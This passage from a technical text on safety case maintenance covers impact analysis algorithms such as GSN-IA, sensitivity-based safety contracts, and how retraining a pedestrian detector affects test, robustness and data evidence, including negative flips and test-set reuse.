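The 5-second claim still holds because of two features that engineers can build into an argument from the start. The first is a safety margin, where the evidence shows more than the claim requires. Kelly and McDermid compare it to the crumple zone of a car. If a hazard must occur less than once in a million years and an analysis puts it at less than once in ten million, the estimate can get several times worse and still support the claim.

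The second is diverse evidence, meaning two or more items that would each be sufficient alone. Its value depends on the items being independent. If a code analysis and a test both relied on the same wrong description of the hardware, that mistake could invalidate both.

*Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat) calculates how far the probability of each failure can rise before a claim fails. It starts from a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that can cause an unwanted event. In its example, the event is an aircraft's braking computer losing the pilot's commands. The probability of this event must stay below 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per flight. The paper assumes that it is currently about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, which leaves a margin of 3.15 × 10⁻⁵.

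One possible cause is a monitor that wrongly reports a fault. This failure is enough to cause the event without any other, so any increase in its probability adds directly to the total. The probability is now 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ and can rise by the whole margin, to about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. Jaradat and colleagues define sensitivity as the permitted increase divided by the current value:

3.15 × 10⁻⁵ / 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 39

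A low number means a sensitive component, and this component has the lowest number in the tree. By contrast, an electronics failure in one of the computer's two channels does no harm unless something else fails too. The probability of such an electronics failure is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and could rise to about 14%, more than 900 times its present value.

The researchers record each result in a safety contract. The contract guarantees that the total stays within its limit, provided that only the named failure becomes more likely, by no more than the stated amount, that this failure remains independent of the others, and that the structure of the fault tree stays the same. The contract also refers to the GSN claim it concerns. If a change stays within the stated amount, the only work needed on the argument is to update the contract.

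The conditions matter because all the contracts share the same margin. If the monitor and a second critical part each used its full allowance, the total would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ + 2 × 3.15 × 10⁻⁵ = 6.45 × 10⁻⁵, almost twice the limit. After one change, engineers should therefore recalculate every contract that depends on the same fault tree. The published contract for the monitor also mistakenly gives the highest permitted value, 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, as the permitted increase. An increase of that size would bring the total to 3.38 × 10⁻⁵, which exceeds the limit.

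*Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) extends the idea to systems in service by comparing such thresholds with operating data. A team could compare a detector's miss rate with its threshold in the same way. However, the team could not apply the method to the network's internals, because nobody can construct a fault tree from its weights.

### An algorithm that follows the links

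Following links by hand becomes impractical in large arguments, and the challenged elements are only obvious if someone already knows which parts of the system the change affects. Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2017), in *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*, present an algorithm, GSN-IA, that begins with the system itself. It needs the following inputs:

- models of the old and the new system, such as diagrams of the components and the messages between them
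- the existing GSN argument
- the trace links between the old system and the argument
- three sets that describe the change: the added, the deleted and the modified elements
- a slicer, which is a program that finds everything in a system model that depends on a given element.

The analysis marks each element of the argument "revise", "recheck" or "reuse". "Revise" means its wording may have to change because it refers to something the engineers have deleted or modified. "Recheck" means the wording can stay, but a claim may no longer be true or an item of evidence may be stale. "Reuse" means the element can remain as it is. For example, a claim that contains a function's name needs revision if the programmers rename the function, and rechecking if they change how it works but keep the name. GSN-IA assumes that a revised element always needs rechecking too.

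Kokaly and colleagues use the example of a car with a powered sliding door, which must not move when the car is travelling faster than 15 km/h. A speed unit sends the car's speed to a door controller, which powers the motor only at or below that limit. A redundant switch on the power line also checks the speed and cuts the power above 15 km/h, even if the controller is wrong. Six claims, B1 to B6, support the safety goal. The manufacturer then removes the redundant switch.

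| Line | What GSN-IA does | Result for the door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps the trace links that still apply to the new system | Drops the links to the switch |
| 2 | Expands the deleted and modified elements to everything that depends on them in the old system | Starts at the switch and reaches the door controller |
| 3 | Expands the added and modified elements in the same way in the new system | Finds nothing, since the engineers only deleted something |
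| 4 | Follows the links from all these elements to the argument and lists what it finds for rechecking | Finds B2, which is about the door controller, among others |
| 5 | Follows the links from the deleted and modified elements alone and lists what it finds for revision | Finds B3 to B6 and their evidence, which refer to the switch |
| 6 | Adds the neighbours of the elements on the revision list to the recheck list | Adds elements next to B3 to B6 |
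| 7 | Climbs from the recheck list to the claims above, until it finds no more | Reaches the safety goal |
| 8 | Assigns the marks, with "revise" taking priority | Marks eight elements "revise", four "recheck" and the others "reuse" |

Line 6 adapts the rules of Kelly and McDermid, so it follows links up, down and sideways, but only for one step, except that a changed context reaches everything that inherits it. Line 7 repeats as often as necessary but follows links only upwards, from evidence to claims and from smaller claims to larger ones. Otherwise, a doubt about one test could spread up to the top claim and back down to every other test.

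How much the slicer finds depends on how finely the model divides the system. A weights file is a single element, so any retraining counts as a change to the whole network.

The marks show where to look, but the engineer must decide what to write. Kokaly (2019), in *Managing Assurance Cases in Model Based Software Systems*, works through a five-claim version of the example to the end. The engineer deletes the two claims that are only about the switch, removes the reference to the switch from a third, confirms that the claim about the door controller still holds, and keeps the one about the speed signal. The engineer can then prove that the three remaining claims imply the safety goal.

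### Soundness and precision

An impact analysis is sound if the set of elements it marks, *M*, contains every element in *F*, the set that the change actually affects. Its precision is the share of marked elements that the change affects, or |*F* ∩ *M*| / |*M*|. A method that marks the entire argument is always sound, but it saves no work.

Suppose a change affects 6 of the 40 elements in an argument. One method marks 15 elements, including all 6, so it is sound and has a precision of 6/15 = 40%. Another marks only 5, all correctly, so its precision is 100%, but it is unsound because it misses the sixth affected element, which the engineer will then never look at. The second result is worse for safety. Most methods make the opposite error and mark too many elements.

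Kokaly proves that a general version of the algorithm is sound. An argument element can depend on a change in three ways. It may mention something that the engineers changed, which the trace links find. It may mention something in the system that depends on the change, which the slicer and the trace links find together. Or it may depend on another element of the argument that the change affects, which the rules for spreading impact through the argument find. The proof therefore assumes that every mention of a system element has a trace link and that the slicer finds every dependency. It covers deletions and modifications, but not all the effects of additions.

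The sliding door example shows how easily the assumption about links can fail. Kokaly and colleagues mark B1 "reuse" because it has no link to any system component. In Kokaly's later version, the corresponding claim is that the speed unit sends accurate speed information to the door controller. If B1 had been linked to the door controller, it would have been marked "recheck" for the same reason as B2. The missing link is harmless here because removing the switch probably does not disturb the speed signal, but in another system a claim that is no longer true could be marked "reuse" because it lacks a link.

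Soundness leads to unnecessary rechecking of claims about the system as a whole. Kokaly's example is a claim that no passenger dies in 99.5% of collisions at 80 km/h. Because the claim names the vehicle, and every part belongs to the vehicle, the algorithm marks the claim for rechecking after any change, even to the colour of the headlights. The top claim of a safety case is usually about the whole system.

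Kokaly also tried the method on a system that keeps a car in its lane, with nine system diagrams and an argument of 100 elements. Deleting the audible alarm led to marks on 14 elements. Modifying the path prediction led to marks on 20, although no element had a direct link to that part of the system. Changing how the system turns off led to 24 marks in one subsystem and 28 in another, which suggests that engineers could use the tool to compare designs.

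Kokaly reports a saving of 72% to 82% compared with manual analysis, but the comparison assumes that an engineer working by hand would recheck all 100 elements. An experienced engineer would probably skip many of them. Kokaly also created the links to the argument by hand and included only the obvious ones, so a more complete set might have led to more marked elements. The study does not establish how many of the marked elements the changes actually affected, so the precision is unknown.

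### Reducing false alarms

GSN-IA is conservative by design, and Kokaly and colleagues propose six refinements that use additional knowledge to reduce the work. The simplest links each identifier in a claim to the system, instead of linking the whole claim. For instance, claim B3 states that the speed unit sends accurate vehicle speed information to the redundant switch. Its identifiers are the speed unit, the vehicle speed and the switch. If only the switch has changed, the engineer need not examine the other two.

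To estimate the saving, the researchers assume that a revision costs 2 units and a recheck costs 1. The cost of revising a claim also grows with the number of identifiers in it that need attention, so a claim with *n* of them costs 2 × (1 + *n*). B3 and B4 have three identifiers each, B5 has six and B6 has two. The algorithm also marks four items of evidence for revision and four elements for rechecking. With links to whole claims, the total is:

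2 × [(1 + 3) + (1 + 3) + (1 + 6) + (1 + 2) + 4] + 1 × 4 = 2 × 22 + 4 = 48

With links to single identifiers, only the switch needs attention in each of the four claims:

2 × [(1 + 1) + (1 + 1) + (1 + 1) + (1 + 1) + 4] + 1 × 4 = 2 × 12 + 4 = 28

The effort falls by about 42%. The engineer still has to open the same twelve elements, so the saving comes entirely from reading less of the four claims. The values for effort per unit are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out the work of creating and maintaining the finer links. The refinement also requires a program to recognise the identifiers in the claims, which is difficult in free prose.

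Another refinement considers the kind of change. Suppose a door can be "open" or "closed", a claim concerns what happens when it is open, and programmers add a third state, "stuck". An expert can record in advance, in a table of sensitivities, that new states do not affect this claim, so the algorithm does not flag it. If the claim were about a door that is "not closed", the new state would matter, because a stuck door may not be closed. The method is therefore sound only if the expert has filled in the table correctly.

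A third refinement uses the logic of the argument. If any one of several smaller claims is enough to support a larger one, and at least one of them is unaffected, the larger claim is still true and does not need to be rechecked. To apply this rule, the algorithm needs input identifying the smaller claims as alternatives, which a GSN diagram does not show unless its author states it in the strategy. The refinement also ignores confidence. In the reactor example, it would leave the 5-second claim unmarked despite the flaw in the timing tool, because the test result still supports the claim. Kelly and McDermid would want an engineer to notice that the support is now weaker. Kokaly and colleagues leave confidence to future work.

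The most specialised refinement concerns the integrity levels in the car safety standard ISO 26262, which run from A to D. Higher levels require more rigorous development and testing. The sliding door's safety goal has level C. Because the controller and the redundant switch were sufficiently independent, the standard allowed the engineers to develop the controller's requirement, B2, to level B and the switch's requirement, B4, to level A. Without the switch, B2 must meet level C.

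The evidence for B2 is now insufficient, because level C requires an additional kind of unit test that compares the code with the model. An engineer who rechecked only whether B2 was true might miss this, because the controller still does not power the motor above 15 km/h. The refined algorithm marks the level for revision separately from the claim. It assumes that the standard's tables and rules are sound.

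### Additions and product lines

If engineers add a component, GSN-IA can find existing claims that the addition affects, but it cannot identify missing claims, because trace links lead only to claims that have already been written. For example, a night mode for the pedestrian detector might need a new claim about glare from headlights.

*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger et al., 2025) solves part of this problem with templates. A template is a procedure that generates a piece of argument from a system model. For example, it might search the model for every state in which an alarm sounds and write one claim for each. After a change, the program runs the search again. If it finds four such states instead of three, the argument is missing a claim.

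Their method works in two passes. The forward pass starts at the top, updates claims that refer to the old model, and reruns such templates to find missing or obsolete claims. The backward pass starts at the evidence, determines whether each item still supports its claim, and carries the results upwards. The method uses the same three marks as GSN-IA but with different meanings. "Reuse" means the support still holds, "revise" means it is known to be inadequate, and "recheck" means the method cannot determine whether it holds. Each claim receives the worst mark among its strategy and the claims below it, where "revise" is the worst and "reuse" the best.

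The method also covers product lines, which are families of products that share most of their design but have different optional features. Ten independent options allow 1,024 products, so writing a separate safety case for each combination would be impractical. Murphy and colleagues instead write one argument for the whole family and record which combinations each element applies to, so each mark also applies to particular combinations. They prove that the result for any product matches the result of analysing that product alone.

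They demonstrate this on a family of medical infusion pumps, which must not deliver a dose immediately after an alarm. The manufacturer adds a history screen to every pump with a display and introduces a feature that lets users set the infusion rate. Previously assured pumps without a display keep all their assurance. For existing pumps with a display, the engineers must recheck the evidence from model checking, a method that examines every possible behaviour of a model. Pumps with the new feature have an additional alarm that no claim in the argument covers, so the argument is inadequate for them. The manufacturer could therefore release the update for the unaffected pumps while the engineers work on the others.

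This precision depends on how the engineers wrote the argument. When the forward pass reaches a strategy that did not come from a formal template, it marks everything beneath that strategy "recheck". For an argument written entirely by hand, the method would give little more help than a full review. The pump argument is small and incomplete, and the researchers wrote it themselves to show that the method is feasible. They still have to verify each template by hand. A template finds only the kinds of addition that its search covers, so a search for alarms will not reveal a new hazard that has no alarm.

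### Dependencies outside the diagram

A GSN diagram shows which evidence supports which claim, but not how one item of evidence depends on another. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a table of component failures and a fault tree that takes its failure rates from the table. If an engineer corrects the table, the fault tree may need correcting too, although no line in the argument connects the two. They advise engineers to trace such dependencies in a separate model before putting crosses on the diagram to mark the elements a change may affect. They also warn that the analysis is only as good as the match between the diagram and the full safety case, which may contain reasoning that the diagram leaves out.

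The argument for the pedestrian detector has a gap of this kind. Suppose an auditor finds that the labellers ignored people in wheelchairs. An engineer marks the process audit with a cross, and the challenge spreads to LABEL and then to the top claim. If the same labellers also marked the test images, the measured miss rate is unreliable too, because the testers never counted an undetected wheelchair user as a miss. The upward rules of GSN-IA do not carry the challenge from LABEL to MISS, since the two claims are side by side in the diagram. The engineer would find the problem only through a separate record that the audit and the test depend on the same labelling process.

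## What retraining does to the evidence

GSN-IA, the impact analysis of Kokaly and colleagues, starts from a list of what the engineers added, deleted or modified. For the sliding door, the only entry was the redundant switch. When a team retrains the pedestrian detector, the list always includes the weights file, because training changes nearly all the weights. It also includes whatever the team changed to get the new weights, and those changes largely determine how much of the old evidence still applies.

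### Five reasons for new weights

The smallest change is a new random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. A team may also correct labels, add images, replace the architecture, or retrain for a wider operating domain, such as urban roads by night as well as by day. The table shows how each change affects the five items of evidence if the team changes nothing else. Evidence "stands" if it still supports its claim. It is "stale" if it comes from an earlier version and may not hold for the new one. "Check" means that an engineer has to look at the details before deciding.

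| Change | DATA | LABEL | MISS | ROBUST | TIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random seed | Stands | Stands | Stale | Stale | Stands if the runtime is the same |
| Corrected labels | Check | Stale | Stale | Stale | Stands if the runtime is the same |
| Added data | Check | Check | Stale | Stale | Stands if the runtime is the same |
| New architecture | Stands | Stands | Stale | Stale | Stale |
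| Wider operating domain | Stale | Check | Stale | Stale | Check |

If retraining changes only the seed, the images and labels are the same, so the coverage report and the process audit still hold. The test and robustness results, however, are for a weights file that the car will no longer use. TIME still holds if the architecture, the software library and the car's computer are the same. Even then, many detectors merge overlapping boxes after the network has run, and this step takes longer if the new weights produce more boxes. The timing test should therefore have covered the largest number of boxes the software accepts.

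Wrong labels cast doubt on the audit that missed them. The auditors have to find out how the errors arose and whether the corrections are better. The coverage report also needs checking, because an image counted as an empty street may contain a wheelchair user nobody labelled. If test images were mislabelled too, correcting their labels changes the old model's score, so the team has to recalculate it before comparing the old and retrained models.

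The old images still cover the same parts of the domain after new ones are added, so most of the coverage report remains valid. Someone still has to check that the new images belong to the domain and that the people who labelled them followed the process the auditors examined.

A new architecture makes all the evidence about the model out of date, but not the evidence about the data. It can also cause problems for the controller that receives the detector's output. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a written contract for such interfaces, covering, for example, units, coordinate systems and how the component expresses uncertainty. It also recommends versioning the contract together with the model, the training data and the operating domain. Uncertainty needs attention after any retraining, because the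 same network trained with another seed may report different pedestrians at a fixed confidence threshold like SMIRK's.

Widening the operating domain, as in the earlier example of night-time use, calls everything beneath the top claim into question. MISS would be stale even if the team kept the old weights. The process audit may or may not carry over, since labellers who reliably mark people by day may overlook someone in a dark coat at night.

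Trace links make most of these distinctions possible. DATA and LABEL link to the image set, MISS and ROBUST to the weights, and TIME to the architecture, library and hardware. If an engineer had linked TIME to the weights file, TIME would need review after every retraining. MISS and ROBUST are stale in every row. Both link to a single weights file, and no separate part of it deals with low sun or roundabouts, so an engineer cannot tell from the links which inputs the new weights affect. If the team adds 500 pictures of people in low sun, the new detector may also treat people in the rain differently.

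Sculley and co-authors, engineers at Google, called this principle "changing anything changes everything". A model weighs its inputs together, so changing one can alter how much the others count. Changing the training settings or the choice of data can have the same effect. Picardi and colleagues add that teams mostly retrain from scratch, which discards everything the old model had learned. Several experiments have measured how much actually changes.

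### Training the same network twice

Every retraining involves chance. If the team adds images, the program shuffles a longer list, so even the old random seed gives a different order. Keeping the same seed and data does not guarantee the same weights, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) compares 50 training runs of an image classifier that used the same seed with runs that used different seeds. With the seed fixed, the standard deviation of the accuracy was still 74% of what it was with different seeds.

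An object detector's average score hardly changes when it is retrained with a new seed. In *Order Matters* (2026), four detectors trained with three seeds each had standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.15 points of average precision, on scores of about 50. One of them scored 48.7, 48.9 and 48.6. *NIF* (2026) reports a similar spread, at most about 0.1 points, for two detectors used on aerial photographs. An average over the whole test set cannot show whether the detectors found the same objects, so these figures are not enough to conclude that a new seed changes nothing important.

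In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained a small classifier, ResNet-18, twice on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The two models had nearly equal error rates, 30.24% and 30.29%, but 6.44% of the test images were negative flips, meaning that the old model classified them correctly and the new one did not. A positive flip is the reverse.

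Negative flips made up 6.44% of the images. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.6976 × 0.3029, or about 21%. The two runs therefore had trouble with many of the same images, and for most images the outcome did not change. "Changing anything changes everything" overstates these results, but a safety engineer cannot ignore negative flips at this rate.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports a larger experiment with 50 copies of a bigger classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seed. Their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, yet two copies disagreed on 16% of the images on average. This disagreement rate is higher than a negative flip rate because it also counts positive flips and images that both copies got wrong in different ways.

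Language models behave similarly. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on each of 13 tasks with five random seeds. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85.05% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but two runs gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average. On COPA, where the model chooses the more likely cause or effect of an event, accuracy was 73.2% and two runs disagreed on 32% of the questions. Runs tended to agree more on tasks with more training data, though the correlation was moderate.

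Variation between runs also makes it hard to attribute an improvement to a particular change. If the detector improves after the team adds the low-sun images, the cause may be the images or chance, and a single run of each version is not enough to tell which. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language-model training, uses runs that differ only in their seed as the control condition, to measure how much results vary when nothing else changes. This spread was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote.

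Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated the consequences for comparisons between methods in medical imaging. For tasks such as outlining a tumour, they add the seed variation of both methods, δ_A and δ_B, to the uncertainty that comes from the limited number of test cases:

SE² = SE_test² + δ_A² + δ_B²

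A larger test set reduces SE_test but not the two δ terms. If each δ is 1 percentage point, even an infinite test set would leave a standard error of √2 ≈ 1.4 points. In the simulations, one method had to lead by more than 3 points for the researchers to be confident it was better. They estimated δ from studies with only a few hundred cases and expect less variation on larger test sets.

MISS is a claim about one weights file, not a comparison between methods, so a proper test of that file is good evidence whichever seed produced it. Variation between seeds would matter if the team skipped the test and argued that the old result still applies because the training procedure is the same.

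### Equal scores and different behaviour

Two models can have the same score but behave differently because the data leave some of their properties undetermined. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* illustrates this with an epidemic model that has only two unknowns. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and *D* is the duration of the infection. If the observed growth rate is 0.2 per day, the data fit β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 days and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 days equally well. About 30% of the population has the disease at the peak with the first pair of values, compared with less than 5% with the second. The forecast depends on where the fitting program starts. A network has millions of unknowns, so its training data can leave much more undetermined.

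The 50 classifiers differed most on images unlike those in training. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 2.4 points, more than twenty times that on ordinary images. A classifier that did slightly better than the others on ordinary images was not reliably better on damaged ones. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, two classifiers disagreed on 51% of the images. A larger model that had first trained on a much bigger collection did better, but its copies still disagreed on 6% of ordinary images and 25% of ObjectNet images.

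The ROBUST claim covers disturbances such as blur and pixelation. Retraining with a new seed can make the detector worse on blurred or pixelated images without changing its miss rate, so passing the MISS test again does not replace the robustness test.

Medical models had the same problem with new equipment. The researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a camera type absent from the training data. The models' scores varied more on these images than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller sample (287 images against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference. A car manufacturer that changes its camera supplier could face the same problem.

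### Negative flips after an update

An update changes the number of errors by the difference between the two kinds of flip:

new errors − old errors = negative flips − positive flips

The overall score shows only this difference. The following results from Yan and colleagues correspond to three of the five changes. The last column follows from the other three columns.

| Change | Old error | New error | Negative flips | Positive flips |
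|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| Larger network | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% |
| Twice as many images per class | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% | 8.91% |

Both improved models had fewer negative flips than the network that Yan and colleagues simply retrained, but negative flips still affected 4% to 5% of the images. Starting from the old model's weights instead of from scratch did not prevent them. The rate was higher than any in the table, at 8.05%, when the new model had to distinguish 1,000 classes and the old one only 500 of them. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that additional classes narrow the margins between neighbouring ones. For example, if the detector team adds cyclists as a class, the detector may start to mistake people pushing bicycles for cyclists.

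Robustness can regress in the same way. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) compared seven public classifiers designed to withstand small malicious changes to an image. Each of 2,000 test images counted as vulnerable if an algorithm found a change, within a fixed limit, that made the classifier fail. Replacing a classifier with a more robust one made roughly 2% to 6% of the images newly vulnerable. In one replacement, the share of vulnerable images fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, although 6.3% of the images became newly vulnerable. The seven classifiers differ in architecture and training method, so retraining with only a new seed may have a smaller effect.

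Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in updates to publicly available language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They divide the number of flips by the number of answers the old model got right, whereas Yan and colleagues divide by all test cases. These are some of their results:

| Update | Task | Change in accuracy | Right before | Of these, wrong after |
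|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | School mathematics | +3.1 points | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | School mathematics | +35.6 points | 657 | 32 (4.9%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | School mathematics | +4.8 points | 1,047 | 85 (8.1%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Programming | +18.3 points | 67 | 17 (25.4%) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Multiple-choice questions | +2.1 points | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Competition mathematics | +1.8 points | 449 | 248 (55.2%) |

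The flip rate depends heavily on the denominator. The 365 flips on multiple-choice questions are 29.3% of the old model's correct answers but 12.2% of the 3,000 questions.

Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, reduced the influence of luck by asking each model 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Average accuracy rose from 44.9% for Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% for Qwen 3, but while the newer model was reliably better on 306 questions, it was reliably worse on 254. The median shift on these questions was nine answers in ten. Qwen 3 did worse than its predecessor in law but better in economics, physics and psychology, whereas Llama 3.1 did worse than Llama 3 in physics.

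Cacioli also tested a simpler comparison that used only one answer per question. For the Llama update, it missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. A detector normally gives the same output for the same image, but it may miss a person in one frame and find them in the next, so a comparison based on single frames can be similarly misleading.

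The number of flips also depends on how an application uses the model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, the regression rate from Llama 3 to 3.1 was 6.7%, and a different prompt led to much higher rates for nearly all the model families. Going back from 3.1 to 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements. For a safety case, going back has one advantage, because the evidence about the old weights file applies again if nothing else has changed.

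If engineers could predict negative flips, they would know more about which inputs the new weights affect. Sheng and Lu tested several signals, including the new model's confidence and the distance between the two models' probabilities. They scored each signal by how often it ranked a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen non-flip, so guessing scores 50%. On the larger set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence scored 82% to 85% when they counted only questions the old model had answered correctly. It scored only 59% to 63% on all the questions, and in service nobody knows which ones the old model would answer correctly. Other signals often did better on programming tasks, but none was best for every update.

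Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of inputs to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three cases they report in detail, because the old model also gets wrong some inputs that the new one gets right. Training methods can make negative flips rarer, but the team still has to test for them.

### A regression that the total conceals

Suppose the detector team has a test set of 1,000 pedestrians in daylight, including 50 children. The old detector misses 10 people, all of them adults. The new one misses 8, including 6 whom the old one detected. Four of those 6 are children.

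| Group | Number | Old detector misses | New detector misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 950 | 10 (1.1%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| Children | 50 | 0 (0%) | 4 (8%) |
| All | 1,000 | 10 (1.0%) | 8 (0.8%) |

MISS still holds. With 8 misses among 1,000 pedestrians, the testers can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 1.4%, which is within the 2% limit. But the miss rate among children has risen from 0% to 8%, even though the 6 negative flips and 8 positive ones look like a modest improvement overall.

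Fifty children is a small sample, so chance might explain the result. If the true miss rate for children were 2%, the detector would miss four or more of the 50 in fewer than two tests in a hundred. That is fairly strong evidence of a problem if the team had planned to look at children separately. It is weaker if the team searched through many groups for a bad result. Among twenty separate groups of 50 people, each with a true miss rate of 2%, at least one would look this bad about 30% of the time. In that case, the team should test the detector on more children.

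The old result for children was also weaker than it looked. A detector that misses none of 50 children could still have a true miss rate of up to 5.8%, at 95% confidence. To show a rate below 2% for this group alone, the testers would have needed at least 149 children.

An impact analysis would mark MISS for rechecking, and the engineer would find that the new test supports it. Nothing else would be marked, because the argument contains no claim about children. To catch such a regression, the team has to decide which groups matter, collect enough test images of each, and state a limit for each group in the argument. It should also list the negative flips, because someone can look through six images and would probably notice the four children among them.

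### Using the same test set again

Collecting and labelling new test images after every retraining is expensive, so a team may want to keep using the old ones. Reusing them weakens the evidence, even if each test is sound on its own.

Consider again the smallest test for MISS, with 149 independently chosen pedestrians and no misses allowed. A detector whose true miss rate is just above 2% has a chance of about 0.98¹⁴⁹, or 4.9%, of passing. If the team tests ten such detectors, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 49%. To keep the total at 5%, the team can divide this allowance equally and give each version 0.5%. It then needs a number of pedestrians *n* for which

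0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.005

The smallest such number is 263. All ten versions can use the same 263 pedestrians, because the chance that at least one bad version passes is at most the sum of the separate chances. The number of pedestrians needed rises slowly with the number of versions, reaching 377 for a hundred versions.

This calculation requires the team to fix all the versions before it sees any results. In practice, developers look at one result and then decide what to build next. Suppose that they learn only whether each version passed. Depending on the first result, there are two possible second versions, then four possible third versions, and so on. Over ten rounds this makes

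1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

possible versions. The team will test only ten of them, but it cannot know in advance which ten, so the allowance has to cover all 1,023. The test now needs 492 pedestrians.

The problem is much worse if the developers see which pedestrians the detector missed. They can collect similar pictures, add them to the training set and retrain until the detector finds those people. The new version passes partly because the developers have fitted it to the test, and it may be no better at finding anyone else. The 95% confidence calculation assumes that the choice of test pedestrians had no influence on the detector, which is no longer true. A modestly larger sample can't correct for this, because the number of possible next versions is enormous.

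Developers can also end up choosing a lucky version without looking at any images, by training with many seeds and keeping the version with the best test score. *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports a trial of up to 10,000 seeds on a standard image classification task. The variation was not very large overall, but it was surprisingly easy to find a seed that did much better or much worse than average. Some of the chosen version's lead may therefore be luck with those particular test images, which will not help on the road.

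The provenance record should therefore include every version that the team tested, including the failures. If fifty detectors all have a true miss rate just above 2%, and each is tested on its own sample of 149 pedestrians, there is a 92% chance that at least one passes. An assessor who sees only that one will think the evidence for MISS is much stronger than it is.

AMLAS requires verification on data that the developers have not seen. Once they have studied the misses in a test set, that set no longer meets this requirement for the next version, although they can still use it to look for faults. A team that expects to retrain often should therefore keep some test images in reserve.

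## Deciding which parts of the argument must be redone

An engineer who knows the pedestrian detector can see immediately that a new random seed does not affect the labelling audit. A large safety case may require hundreds of such judgements after every retraining. GSN-IA helps little because it marks every claim that links to the weights file. Several groups have proposed methods specifically for learned components, but most have only illustrated their method on an example.

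### Changes to the operating domain

Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*, start from a change in the component's input space, the range of inputs it may receive. Their approach works out, partly automatically, how the change affects other artefacts, such as datasets and performance requirements, and then recommends ways for the safety engineer to handle the effects. They focus on arguments that the development data are sufficient, which corresponds to the DATA claim in the detector's argument. They built the approach into FASTEN, a modelling environment for safety engineering, and demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector for automated driving.

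*Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2024) gives the example of a pedestrian's pose. If engineers discover that pose affects detection, they should add it to the description of the operating domain, and a safety expert should check how this affects the argument. Annotations mark the information that is sensitive to change, and the analysis uses them to trace the change from one artefact to the next.

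The detector from the earlier sections shows why the analysis has to involve numbers as well as links. Its 20,000 training images covered 36 parts of the operating domain, an average of 556 images per part. If the team distinguishes four poses, such as standing, walking, sitting and bending, there are 144 parts with an average of 139 images. If the data requirements call for at least 200 images in every part, the dataset no longer meets them, although the images and weights are unchanged. The team cannot count the images in each part until someone has labelled the poses. As with children, the team may also need a separate limit on the miss rate for people who are bending down.

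Rabe's 2026 doctoral plan, *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes to define the link between domain and data mathematically. The operating domain is a set of scenarios, each combining the possible movements of the vehicle and of other road users with an environment. A support function maps each scenario *s* to *S*(*s*), the set of data points that show it. The dataset is complete if no *S*(*s*) is empty, and its support is sufficient if every *S*(*s*) contains at least some minimum number of data points. Another property is whether the data represent the domain without bias.

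With such a mapping, engineers could compare the old and new sets of scenarios and list those that still need data. Rabe also wants to use the mapping to remove data points the domain does not require. A detector already in service would then have to be retrained again. Rabe plans to test the approach on three public driving datasets and several kinds of network, but there is no evidence yet that it preserves safety-relevant performance.

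### Conditions that a program can check

A trace link shows only that a change may affect an item of evidence. If engineers also record a condition that the evidence must meet, a program can sometimes check whether it still does. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) proposes this for components in environments that keep changing. Engineers attach semantic tags, which identify subject matter, to the safety case and express each item of evidence as a metric or a logical formula. After a change, a query over the argument finds the evidence that has become invalid. The paper illustrates this with a camera-based emergency brake for a factory vehicle, but does not measure how many invalid items such queries would find in practice.

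For the pedestrian detector, the tags and conditions might look like this:

| Evidence | Tags | Condition |
|---|---|---|
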